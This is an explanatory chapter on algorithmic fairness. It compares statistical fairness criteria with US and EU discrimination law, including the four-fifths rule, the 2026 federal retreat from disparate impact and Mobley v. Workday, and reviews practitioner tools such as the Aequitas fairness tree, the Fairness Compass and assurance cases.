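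Ben Green argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022) that the impossibility results seem so constraining because researchers examine one decision in isolation. He says they should also examine the social relations that produce the difference between groups, and why the decision makes that difference so harmful. A court could then support efforts to reduce the inequality behind different arrest rates, or change the decision itself, for example by detaining far fewer people before trial. If little depends on a risk score, the choice between equal error rates and predictive parity matters much less. *Relative notions of fairness* similarly suggests that it may be better to abandon prediction where base rates differ so much that large error gaps are unavoidable.

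These reforms are slow, and a lender can't reform the labour market that makes its applicants unequal. Reformers also need numbers to show that something is wrong. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, list problems that researchers found by measuring disparities, including a health algorithm that passed over sick Black patients, advertisements for senior jobs that reached fewer women, and face recognition that made more mistakes with Black women. A patient passed over by the health algorithm could not have discovered the pattern from her own case. *Relative notions of fairness* therefore rejects the view that statistical criteria have no moral content, and treats them as one component of fairness, alongside procedural protections.

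### Narayanan's "category error"

Narayanan co-wrote that chapter but has since become more pessimistic. The category error named in his essay's title is treating an answer about an algorithm's statistics as an answer about the whole decision-making system.

Even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, Narayanan argues, we could still object to jailing people for crimes they might commit, or to scores that defendants can't understand or challenge. Vendors of hiring tools advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but he knows of none that has allowed independent researchers to test whether its product predicts job performance. Journalists found that one video tool gave a candidate a much higher score after they digitally added glasses or a bookshelf. If employers use such tools to avoid fixing a broken hiring process, he argues, making the tools fair leaves that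 process broken.

Narayanan concludes that the fairness movement has been only minimally effective at preventing harm. He credits it with some successes, achieved under public or legal pressure. Amazon scrapped a résumé screener biased against women, Facebook changed how it targets advertisements, and police in the UK revised a tool that flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods. Elsewhere, he thinks, treating the problem as discrimination failed because the disparity was a symptom of a broken institution, because people lacked explanations and appeals, or because the dispute was really political. As an example of a political dispute, in 2016 white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Narayanan thinks democratic politics, not scholarship, should settle how much of the country's history a retailer should make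 up for.

He wants researchers to study "algorithmic bureaucracies" instead, meaning the whole organization that sets goals, turns them into policies and applies them to individuals. This would include measuring things that fairness researchers usually ignore. For example, the legal scholars Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people whether they would rather be the victim of certain crimes or spend various periods in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention does so much harm that no existing risk tool can identify anyone dangerous enough to justify it.

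The charge of a category error is too strong for people who use fairness criteria only as evidence, as Fleisher recommends. Narayanan himself says fairness metrics can serve as diagnostics but never as constraints. The charge does apply to a vendor who offers a passed audit as proof of fairness.

Kentucky's use of risk assessment for bail shows why both the tool and the institution need attention. After the state introduced it, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. Stevenson found that this happened because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did, not because the tool was more biased. Within any one county, release increased by similar amounts for both races. No fairness check on the scores could have revealed this, and Stevenson had to count releases by race and county to find it.

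## Discrimination law and the fairness criteria

American and European law both distinguish treating a person worse because of their group from applying a neutral rule that leaves a group worse off. The two prohibitions require different evidence and allow different defences, so the same audit of a model may be enough to start a case under one and be barely relevant under the other.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

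The main American statute on employment discrimination is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin. Lending and housing have their own statutes. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of one of these characteristics. Employers seldom admit to it, so since *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* in 1973 courts have let applicants prove it indirectly. In a typical case, a woman shows that she was qualified and that the employer turned her down and kept looking for candidates. The employer must then give a legitimate reason. She wins if she persuades the court that this reason is a pretext and that the employer rejected her because of her sex. An employer can occasionally defend open discrimination by religion, sex or national origin as a genuine requirement of the job, but never by race.

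No fairness metric can establish an employer's reason for choosing a model, since an employer that chose its model to limit hiring from one group can have the same hiring rates as one that never looked at those rates. However, courts accept statistics as evidence of motive, especially in suits over a "pattern or practice" of discrimination.

Disparate impact needs no proof of motive. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), an employer required a high school education or a pass in an intelligence test. Neither had much to do with the jobs, and both excluded Black applicants disproportionately. The Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII even without discriminatory intent, and Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), sets out the steps of proof. (The office advises the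 rest of the US government on the law.)

1. The claimant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

A comparison of hiring rates covers only part of step 1, because the claimant must also show what caused the gap. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), the workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery were mostly nonwhite and the company's other employees mostly white. The Supreme Court held that these figures alone were not enough to make a case. With a hiring model, the gap might come from the job advertisement, the model or the interviews. The statute allows a claimant to treat the whole process as one practice if its elements can't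 be separated, which should help someone challenging a model with 150 interacting inputs.

Step 2 depends on the target variable. Equal true positive rates show that a model identifies the same share of the workers recorded as good by the employer in each group. If the record is a manager's appraisal, the employer still has to show that appraisals reflect the work. Step 3 requires comparing models, and a statistic about one model can't show whether a better one exists. Cofone's point about model multiplicity suggests that a better one often exists, but the employer usually holds the data needed to find it.

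### Direct and indirect discrimination

European Union law makes a similar distinction but draws the boundaries differently. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably, on a ground such as race or sex, than one treats or would treat another person in a comparable situation. It does not require intent to discriminate. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the defendant can show that the rule or practice is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim.

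In both direct and indirect discrimination cases, the claimant presents facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the defendant must then prove that it did not discriminate. A defendant can justify direct discrimination only on grounds listed in the legislation, such as a genuine occupational requirement, though the rules on age are looser. Classifying a case as direct therefore removes the general defence that the practice served a business need.

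Deciding who is in a comparable situation is a legal judgment, and an audit that gets it wrong can miss a difference in treatment. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had put its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, supposedly to prevent tampering, and at less than two metres elsewhere. The EU's Court of Justice let a shopkeeper who was not Roma bring a claim, because the practice disadvantaged her along with her neighbours. It also thought the practice offensive and stigmatizing. An audit comparing Roma and other residents within the district would have found no difference, because the meters were equally high for both groups.

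An older case may matter more to firms with opaque models. Danfoss, a Danish employer, paid supplements under a system that its staff could not understand, and women earned less than men on average. The Court held in 1989 that, because the system was opaque, this difference in averages was enough to require Danfoss to prove that the system did not discriminate.

### The four-fifths rule

American agencies have a numerical guide to when a gap in hiring deserves attention. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, adopted with other agencies in 1978. They generally treat a gap as evidence of adverse impact if

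selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group < 0.8

If the lender's applicants had been applying for jobs, the ratio would have been 44/56, or 78.6%, just below the 80% threshold. One more hire from B would have raised it to 80.4%.

The rule compares groups' hiring rates without adjusting for applicants' qualifications. A gap in those rates is suspicious only if a fair process would normally select the groups at similar rates, so the rule comes close to assuming "we're all equal", with some tolerance. The guidelines let an employer rebut this assumption with a validation study showing that the test predicts job performance or represents the work. The employer therefore has to prove that a difference in scores reflects a difference in ability to do the job.

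A more accurate model can do worse under this rule. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, of whom 60 in A and 40 in B would be good at the job. A model that selected 95% of the good workers and 5% of the others in each group would take 59 people from A and 41 from B, so B's selection rate would be 69.5% of A's. A model that predicted perfectly would take 60 and 40, which lowers the ratio to 66.7%.

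Failing the rule does not establish liability, because the employer can still win at the later steps and the gap may be due to chance. Chance alone would produce a gap of at least 12 percentage points about 9% of the time with 100 applicants in each group, but almost never with 1,000 in each. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), minority firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, passed promotion exams at about half the rate of white firefighters. The Supreme Court nevertheless found no strong evidence that the city would have lost a disparate-impact suit, because the exams were related to the job and nobody had shown that there was an equally good alternative.

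Under the guidelines, a gap small enough to pass can still count as adverse impact if it is significant both statistically and practically, or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying. An employer can also pass despite large differences in rejection rates. If it hires 96% of applicants from group A and 80% from group B, it passes with a ratio of 83%, although it rejects group B's applicants five times as often.

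In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), about 80% of white candidates and 54% of Black candidates passed a written test for promotion. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones. The Supreme Court still let Black candidates who had failed the test sue, because promoting other Black people did not answer their complaint. An employer with the same figures would fail an audit of the test for demographic parity. It would pass an audit of final promotions only if the auditor ignored the advantage to Black candidates.

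### Whether equality law can be automated

European courts have no four-fifths rule. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice considered a British law that required employees to have two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the requirement, a ratio of 89%. The Court thought this gap did not look large enough, but added that a smaller one might count if it lasted a long time.

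Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, argue from cases like this that EU equality law is too contextual to write into software. Somebody must decide which people a rule disadvantages, whom to compare them with, how large a gap matters and what evidence is good enough. The Court has answered these questions case by case, often without statistics. A developer who builds in one comparison group and one threshold decides in advance what the law leaves to judges.

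Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell still want firms to produce statistics for judges to interpret. They recommend conditional demographic disparity, which compares a group's share of rejected applicants with its share of accepted applicants, among people who are alike in some legitimate respect. Among all applicants in the loan example, group B makes up 56% of those rejected and 44% of those accepted. In the Berkeley admissions case, the result depends on whether applicants are compared within departments, and a court would have to decide whether that comparison is legitimate.

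This argument shows that no metric can guarantee legality, but fixed thresholds can still be useful. American law is also contextual, and the four-fifths rule has served there for decades as a reason for closer scrutiny.

In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, also from 2021, Wachter and colleagues make a stronger claim about which criteria suit EU law. They call a criterion "bias preserving" if a perfect predictor of the recorded outcomes would always meet it, because such a criterion accepts whatever inequality the records contain. Equalized odds, equal opportunity and predictive parity are examples. Demographic parity and counterfactual fairness are "bias transforming", because even a perfect predictor can fail them. Wachter and colleagues argue that EU law aims at substantive equality, which means reducing existing inequality as well as not adding to it. They conclude that a firm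 that uses a bias-preserving criterion where groups are already unequal should have to justify its choice.

The distinction is useful, but calling the inequality "bias" assumes part of the answer. If group B really repays less often, equalized odds preserves an inequality that may be unjust but is not an error in the records. Transforming that inequality could also hurt the people the change is meant to help, as with the 12 extra loans in B. There is also a legal difficulty, because EU directives allow governments to adopt positive action for disadvantaged groups but generally don't require private firms to equalize results.

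*Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth, 2023) raises a different objection, that lawyers have been too quick to classify algorithmic bias as indirect discrimination. Amazon's abandoned résumé screener reportedly marked down résumés containing the word "women's". If a court treated that as direct discrimination, Amazon could not defend it as good for business, whatever fairness criterion the screener met.

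### Correcting a model by group

The most obvious way to fix a model whose results are unequal across groups is to use a different threshold for each group, as in Hardt and colleagues' method for equalized odds. In American hiring this is normally illegal. Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The prohibition has no exception for a test that underrates one group. If an exam underrates every applicant in one group by ten points, the employer can replace the exam but can't add ten points to those applicants' scores.

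The objection is that the correction treats individuals differently because of their group. Suppose the employer lowers B's cut-off to 60 and keeps A's at 70. An applicant from A with 65 would have got the job had she belonged to B. She can sue on the same terms as anyone else, since the Supreme Court held in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) that Title VII sets no higher standard for members of majority groups.

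In *Ricci*, New Haven discarded the exam results because too few minority firefighters had passed. The Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city had acted on race without strong evidence that keeping the results would make it liable. But the majority accepted that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance. On that reasoning, a developer who compares several models before launch faces less legal risk than one who changes the scores of people who have already applied.

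Hellman argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that using race in a model only to decide which other facts are informative about a person need not count as disparate treatment. A car insurer that adjusts for one racial group's liking for red cars is arguably using race this way. A court that objects to race playing any role in a decision would probably disagree.

EU law allows slightly more. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men where women were underrepresented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference that allowed for a man's individual circumstances. *Abrahamsson* (2000) ruled out preferring a clearly less qualified candidate. Whether a lower cut-off for group B does this depends on what the score means. If the exam understates the qualifications of applicants from B by ten points, an applicant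 from B with 62 is better qualified than one from A with 70, and the employer could argue that the lower cut-off gives B no preference.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against disparate-impact liability, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). According to the National Association of Realtors' summary, *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*, the order told agencies to give low priority to enforcing any law to the extent that it includes such liability, in employment and elsewhere. It also told the attorney general to consider whether federal authority overrides state laws. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) objects that disparate-impact liability forces institutions to rebalance outcomes along racial lines.

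The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion followed on June 9, 2026, at the EEOC's request. It finds the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional but does not reject disparate impact altogether. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Almost every job qualification has a disparate impact on some group, as Heriot (2020) argues in *Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal*.
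2. If effects alone can make an employer liable, the employer must either produce expensive validation studies or change its decisions to improve the racial balance.
3. The government may not push employers into racial discrimination that it could not practise itself.
4. Disparate impact is therefore constitutional only as a way of detecting practices that were probably intended to discriminate.

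The argument depends heavily on its second premise, which has the least evidence behind it. New Haven did act on race to avoid a suit, but an employer can also replace an unequal test with a better one, which the third step of proof encourages. *Griggs* is also hard to reconcile with the conclusion, because the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent there. The opinion's reply is that there was at least a serious risk of it.

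The opinion keeps all three steps of proof but makes each easier for employers. Claimants must show that the specific practice caused the gap. Employers need to show only a rational link between the practice and a valid business purpose. Background checks, aptitude tests and SAT scores count as job-related unless a claimant shows otherwise. An alternative practice must be equally effective, including in cost. In the terms used for the four-fifths rule, the starting assumption has moved from "we're all equal" towards "what you see is what you get".

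Lawyers disagree about how much the opinion changes. *Office of Legal Counsel Concludes That Disparate Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), on the Volokh Conspiracy blog, calls it "earth-shattering", whereas *DOJ says EEOC's disparate impact standards are unconstitutional*, from the law firm Constangy, describes the opinion's corrections as closer to minor tweaks. Morenoff (2026) thinks the opinion doesn't go far enough, because he finds no basis in the text of Title VII for any disparate-impact liability. Constangy is right that the steps remain, but a presumption in the employer's favour is a large change for an employer with an unvalidated model.

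The opinion, which is not a court ruling, binds only the EEOC, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green in *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Applicants can still bring federal claims themselves, and many states have their own disparate-impact laws, as the National Law Review notes in *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Disparate Impact Liability Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026). The EEOC had already stopped enforcing such claims. On October 8 it also voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on avoiding inadvertent discrimination in hiring has gone to the White House for review. That description fits the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule.

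The attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states take the opposite position in *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. The California Attorney General's Office announced the guidance in September 2026, in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. The attorneys general maintain that disparate-impact liability remains lawful and that neither the president nor an agency can rewrite a statute. They add that what justifies a disparity depends on the context, such as the needs of a particular profession.

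The Supreme Court may soon make group corrections even riskier. In October 2026 it agreed to hear a challenge to admissions at four selective middle schools in Maryland, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026). Parents say the school district designed a race-neutral policy to admit fewer Asian American students. Lower courts dismissed the case because these students still received a larger share of places than their share of applications. The justices will decide whether such a group must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination.

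Suppose a public employer replaces its model to narrow the hiring gap between A and B, and A's hiring rate falls from 56% to 52% while B's rises from 44% to 48%. Under the lower courts' approach, A's applicants would struggle to bring a claim because A is still hired at a higher rate. If the parents win, the employer's reason for changing the model could be enough for A's applicants to bring one. The case concerns public schools, but Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests it could affect employment law too.

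### Mobley v. Workday

The leading lawsuit over hiring software continues despite these changes. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells human resources software to large employers. The plaintiffs allege that its screening tools discriminated against Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities.

On June 22, 2026, Judge Rita Lin allowed most of the plaintiffs' recent additions to the case, as Claims Journal reported in *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She held that California law can cover applicants outside the state because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters in California. She also let the plaintiffs argue that the software screens out people with disabilities by relying on signs of illness, such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs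 had not followed the right procedure to add it. She did not rule on whether the software discriminates.

Workday denies the allegations and says its technology uses only job qualifications, not protected traits. Workday is claiming fairness through unawareness. The disability claim directly challenges this, since a model can respond to an employment gap without any record of the illness that caused it. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion gives Workday limited help because it concerns Title VII, doesn't address age discrimination, and doesn't bind Judge Lin or change California law.

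### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for developers without choosing a fairness criterion. It classes most systems for hiring and for judging people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Under Article 10, developers of these systems must examine their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. They may process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under special safeguards, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A developer who has left out the sensitive attribute may therefore still be allowed to collect it for testing.

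The Act as adopted set August 2, 2026 as the date these duties would begin to apply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. Postponement would not affect the equality directives, which already apply to decisions made with software. Complying with Article 10 would not be a defence to a discrimination claim, because the article regulates how developers prepare and check their data, while a rejected applicant's claim is about the resulting decision.

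### Which criterion a firm can defend

The legal theory affects which statistic a firm wants to show. Under the Uniform Guidelines, having near-equal selection rates helps a firm avoid agency scrutiny, so something close to demographic parity is the safest result. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, a firm would rather show that a score predicts job performance and means the same thing for everyone, which favours calibration and a single threshold. The table applies both approaches to a private employer using the hiring version of the loan example.

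| The employer's choice | Under the Uniform Guidelines | Under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading |
|---|---|---|
| One model and one cut-off, hiring 56% of A and 44% of B | Evidence of adverse impact; the employer should validate the model | Probably defensible if the model has a plausible link to the job |
| A more accurate model, hiring 59% and 41% | A larger gap to explain, but better evidence of validity | Easier to defend, since it serves the business better |
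| Separate cut-offs, hiring 50% of each group | No adverse impact, but Title VII prohibits the method | Intentional discrimination |
| An equally accurate model with a smaller gap, chosen for that reason | A recommended response | Open to challenge as an attempt to change the racial balance |

The last row shows a tension in the federal position. The opinion treats an employer's refusal to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact as evidence of discrimination, but it also states that race-neutral changes "motivated by the purpose of altering racial balance" are intentional discrimination. An employer that learns of such an alternative model could be at risk whether it adopts the model or not. The office could answer that removing a pointless barrier is different from pursuing a racial target, but an email that mentions the gap might be evidence of either.

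A nationwide employer has to satisfy both readings, because an applicant in California can bring a disparate-impact claim that the EEOC would not. Its best option may be to change what the model is trained to predict, as the manufacturer of the health algorithm did when it stopped treating cost as a measure of need. If an employer finds that its managers' appraisals reward long hours more than good work, it has a reason unrelated to race or sex to replace those appraisals as the target, and the new target may also narrow the gap.

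## How practitioners record and justify their assumptions

An employer that stops training its model on managers' appraisals can defend the change more easily if someone wrote down why the appraisals were a poor measure of good work. Many teams keep no such record. Mothilal and colleagues, who take their definition of an assumption from informal logic, interviewed 22 practitioners about how they notice and handle assumptions in machine learning projects.

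### Twenty-two interviews

The researchers chose the 22 participants from 52 people who answered an open call, favouring those with the most relevant experience. Thirteen were engineers or data scientists and five were managers. In interviews of about an hour each, participants talked about their own projects and then analysed passages from the documentation of the large language models PaLM 2, BLOOM and Llama 2.

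Most of the practitioners looked for assumptions only after something surprised them. One technical lead's team took some of its data for granted until a model did suspiciously well, then checked whether information about the answer had leaked into the inputs. A lead data scientist said such questions often came up only when a result had unexpected consequences for the business. In 2018, after interviewing 35 practitioners and surveying 267, Kenneth Holstein and colleagues had similarly reported that teams often learned of fairness problems only once a product was in use, for example from customers' complaints.

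Checking assumptions only after a surprising result works badly for fairness, because a false assumption can make the results look better and give no one a reason to be suspicious. When the lender wrongly recorded ten repayers in group B as defaulters, equalized odds held exactly in its records. Similarly, the algorithm that used health costs as a measure of need was roughly calibrated for costs.

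Participants also described replacing assumptions with numbers or ratings. A designer who worked with state organizations told the researchers about a risk questionnaire that required teams to write a plan for controlling any risks they found. Some users objected that a team could propose a terrible system and still pass by writing the plan. A machine learning scientist gave users labels of high, medium and low confidence instead of numerical scores, because users would have read meaning into the difference between 0.95 and 0.97. These labels still require an assumption about where "high" begins.

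Participants recorded their assumptions loosely. Some listed them in a section of a requirements document, others mentioned them in a change log, and few revised an entry after acting on it. One technical lead would rewrite an assumption several times to get a short, clear sentence, and later forget what it had meant. The lead data scientist went straight to a language model's datasets and benchmarks and treated the safety documentation as "terms and conditions". So even when an assumption is well recorded, the person who relies on it may never read it.

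The study had 22 volunteers, 18 of them from the Global North and 16 of them men, so it can't show how common these habits are. Asking about assumptions directly probably made participants sound more careful than they are at work, and the researchers acknowledge that it can miss assumptions people don't know they hold. Most of the discussion concerned machine learning in general, not fairness.

### Connecting an assumption to its conclusion

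Participants who recorded assumptions usually didn't say what each one was for. Mothilal and colleagues therefore propose a table that begins with a conclusion or goal, called the target. The user then lists their assumptions about what the target means, why their action is appropriate, and how it will achieve the target. The user also marks whether anyone has openly stated the target and each assumption.

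The worked example comes from the technical report on PaLM 2, Google's language model. In a standard questionnaire, the developers answered "No" when asked whether they had prioritized any perspectives or subgroups among their annotators, the people who label data. The researchers reconstructed three unstated assumptions behind that answer. The right-hand column shows the same method applied to the lender.

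| What the assumption concerns | Target: hire annotators inclusively | Target: lend fairly to groups A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the target | Groups are equally represented by default | Fair lending means that people who repay fare equally well in both groups, as do people who default |
| Appropriateness of the action | Doing nothing is better than raising or lowering any group's share | Equalizing error rates is better than equalizing approval rates |
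| Effect of the action | Hiring that favours no group will be inclusive | Equal error rates in the records will give real repayers equal chances |

Separating the lender's assumptions like this makes it easier to see what could support each one. The lender needs a moral argument for its assumption about what fair lending means, but it can test the one about real repayers by looking at receipts. However, the table has no column for this support or for objections. It also works only for assumptions that somebody has already noticed, and the paper leaves its evaluation to future research.

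### The Aequitas fairness tree

Some tools lead a practitioner through a series of questions to a recommended criterion. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) describes one called a "fairness tree", built for the open-source auditing toolkit of the same name as the paper. Data scientists and policymakers who tried the toolkit before its release complained that it offered too many metrics and no help in connecting them to a real problem. The developers then designed the tree with policymakers.

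Users first decide whether they care about who gets selected or about the system's errors. If they care about selection, they choose between selecting equal numbers from each group and selecting in proportion to group size. If they care about errors, they say whether the intervention helps or hurts people, and then whether it will reach only a very small share of them.

| Answers | Criterion | Assumption that comes with the answers |
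|---|---|---|
| Selection, equal numbers | The same number of people from each group | Neither group size nor need affects what a group should get |
| Selection, in proportion | Demographic parity | Every member of every group has the same claim |
| Errors, hurts, reaches many | Equal false positive rates | The records correctly identify who should have been spared |
| Errors, hurts, reaches few | The same share of mistakes among those selected (predictive parity) | Only the people selected need to fare equally well |
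| Errors, helps, reaches many | Equal opportunity | Help does no harm to people who don't need it |
| Errors, helps, reaches few | Equal false omission rates: the same share of people in need among those not selected | A group's greater need counts against the model |

The assumption in the last row affected one of the developers' own audits. A large American city wanted to offer preventive help to the 150 people most likely to reoffend, out of about 400,000 who had repeated contact with the criminal justice system. Saleiro and colleagues reasoned that unneeded help would hurt nobody and that the city could reach very few people, so they compared false omission rates, the share of people not selected by the model who reoffended. The rate was 5.6% for African Americans and 3.5% for white people, and they counted the difference as bias in the model.

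But the model could hardly have affected these figures. About 17,600 people, or 4.4% of the whole pool, reoffended, and the model correctly selected about 110 of them. When a program leaves out almost everybody, a group's false omission rate is almost the same as its base rate. Judging by the audit's percentages, the pool contained roughly 90,000 African Americans. Even if the city had given all 150 places to African Americans and every choice had been correct, their false omission rate would have fallen only from 5.6% to about 5.5%. The gap may be a good reason to help more people, but it is very weak evidence about whether the model chose the 150 fairly.

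In the textbook chapter *Bias and Fairness*, Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani, three of the toolkit's developers, warn that some metrics are of limited use when a program can reach only a small fraction of those in need. They also say that the tree can't give a single right answer, and they recommend discussing it alongside preliminary results so that people can see the trade-offs of each choice.

### The Fairness Compass

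A more detailed tree comes from Ruf and Detyniecki (2021), in *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI*. Both work for the insurer AXA. Their "Fairness Compass" is an interactive diagram in which users can also write down the reason for each answer. These are its main questions:

| Question | Where the answers lead | Assumption that comes with an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does a law or policy aim to raise a group's representation? | Yes: equal numbers or demographic parity. No: continue | Whoever made the policy has already settled what is fair |
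| Should the groups count as having equal base rates? | Yes: demographic parity. No: continue | Yes: "we're all equal", as a fact or as a way to make up for past injustice. No: the recorded gap is real and may affect decisions |
| Is there a reliable record of the true outcome? | No: demographic parity. Yes: continue | No: equal rates are a safe choice when the records are bad |
| On the way to demographic parity, does a legitimate factor explain the gap? | Yes: equal rates among people who are alike in that factor | The factor is not itself a result of unfairness |
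| Does precision or recall matter more for fairness? | Precision: predictive parity or calibration. Recall: equalized odds or a relative of it | The choice of a "positive" outcome is harmless |
| Does the system produce a score or a yes-or-no answer? | Score: calibration or equal average scores. Yes or no: continue | People will act on equal scores in the same way |
| Which errors matter? | On the recall path, both: equalized odds. Missed positives: equal opportunity. False alarms: equal false positive rates | The other error does too little harm to matter |

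Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the true positive rate. Ruf and Detyniecki suggest that precision usually matters more when a positive prediction leads to a punishment, and recall when it leads to a benefit. They recommend recall for loan approval.

That advice depends on which outcome the lender calls positive, a choice it may have made without thinking about fairness. If its model predicts repayment, a positive prediction leads to a loan, which is a benefit, so the lender compares recall. Recall is 80% in both groups, and the model passes. But the lender could describe the same model, making the same decisions, as predicting default. A positive prediction then leads to a refusal, which is closer to a punishment, so the lender compares precision. Among the people it refuses, 73% in A and 86% in B would have defaulted, so the model fails.

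Equal base rates may be a reason to expect equal approval rates from a fair system, but equal approval rates aren't enough to make a system fair. Ruf and Detyniecki illustrate demographic parity with an invented model for detecting insurance fraud. A third of men's claims and a third of women's are fraudulent, and the model flags a third of each, so it satisfies demographic parity, the criterion that the Compass recommends for equal base rates. Yet it catches only 25% of the men's fraudulent claims, compared with 67% of the women's, and wrongly flags 38% of the men's honest claims, compared with 17% of the women's.

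According to *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023), people can use the Compass properly only if they already have some account of fairness to guide their answers to its questions. *FairCompass* (2023), which builds the Compass's decision tree into a tool for exploring data, warns against treating the result as the correct solution. Its developers found that a reasonable set of answers for the COMPAS data leads to demographic parity, which neither ProPublica nor Northpointe relied on.

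Still, a decision tree can make users notice what a criterion requires. The diagram in *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends predictive parity only after the user has accepted nine conditions, including that the outcome records are reliable, that historical and measurement bias are unlikely, and that false positives matter more than false negatives. If Northpointe had used this diagram to defend COMPAS, it would have had to explain why arrests were a reliable record of crime.

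*Explaining how your AI system is fair* (2021), which shares its authors with the Compass, proposes showing people affected by a system which path its developers took through such a tree, with a note at each step. The proposal assumes that a commonly accepted tree will exist. Without one, a bank could look for a tree that leads to the criterion its model already meets.

### Assurance arguments

An assurance case sets out an argument that a system has some property, with evidence for each part. It records more than a path through a tree of questions, which shows only which answers someone gave. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long used such cases to argue that equipment is safe. *Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021) adapts the method to goals such as fairness.

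A case begins with a goal. Burr and Leslie suggest that it name the system, the setting and the meaning of fairness, because "this tool is fair" is too vague. For example, the goal might be that clinicians' use of a triage tool in a hospital will advance health equity. Claims about the system and how people built it support the goal, and evidence supports those claims. The remaining element is the warrant, an idea they take from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. If you hear a knock and conclude that your friend is probably at the door, the knock supports that conclusion only if you were expecting your friend at about that time.

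In Burr and Leslie's fairness example, the claim is that a model's outputs are fair because the developers trained it to satisfy a particular fairness constraint. The evidence is the result of that training. The argument still needs a reason to think that the constraint suits the setting. Burr and Leslie supply one by stating that a representative group of experts and stakeholders chose the constraint after discussing it.

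This is a reason to regard the choice as legitimate, but it isn't enough to justify the claim that the system is fair. A representative group could choose equalized odds without ever learning that the lender's records list ten repayers as defaulters. The lender needs factual grounds for trusting its records as well as moral grounds for its criterion.

Burr and Leslie want teams to start writing the argument while planning a project and revise it during development and use, because a team might otherwise justify its decisions only after making them all. They also consider the objection that companies could use assurance cases as publicity for unethical projects, and reply that an openly stated argument is easier to challenge. This is true only if critics can also see the evidence, which a company may withhold for commercial or privacy reasons.

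### A clinical example

Kaas, Burr and colleagues (2024), in *Fair by design*, apply the method to a tool that predicts whether patients with type 2 diabetes are at high risk of developing high blood pressure. The top-level claim is that the tool is fair. A supporting claim is that the tool does not discriminate against patients, and below that is a narrower claim about marginalized groups. The team keeps dividing claims this way until evidence can directly support each of the narrowest ones.

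The paper divides the work into design, development and deployment, and identifies fairness claims for each.

| Phase | Examples of claims | Evidence that could support them | What is known about the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | A suitably diverse team defined the problem; the data represent the patients | Records of meetings; an analysis of who is missing from the data | The developers used 42,000 of the 476,000 records of patients with type 2 diabetes in a dataset from Bradford, England |
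| Development | The team cleaned the data properly and had good reasons for its choice of model | A clinician's advice; a comparison of methods for handling missing data | A clinician helped to choose the inputs, and the developers filled gaps with averages from other patients |
| Deployment | Clinicians can understand and question a prediction; someone watches for unequal results | Training records; regular checks by patient group; rules for disagreements | Clinicians were not yet using the tool |

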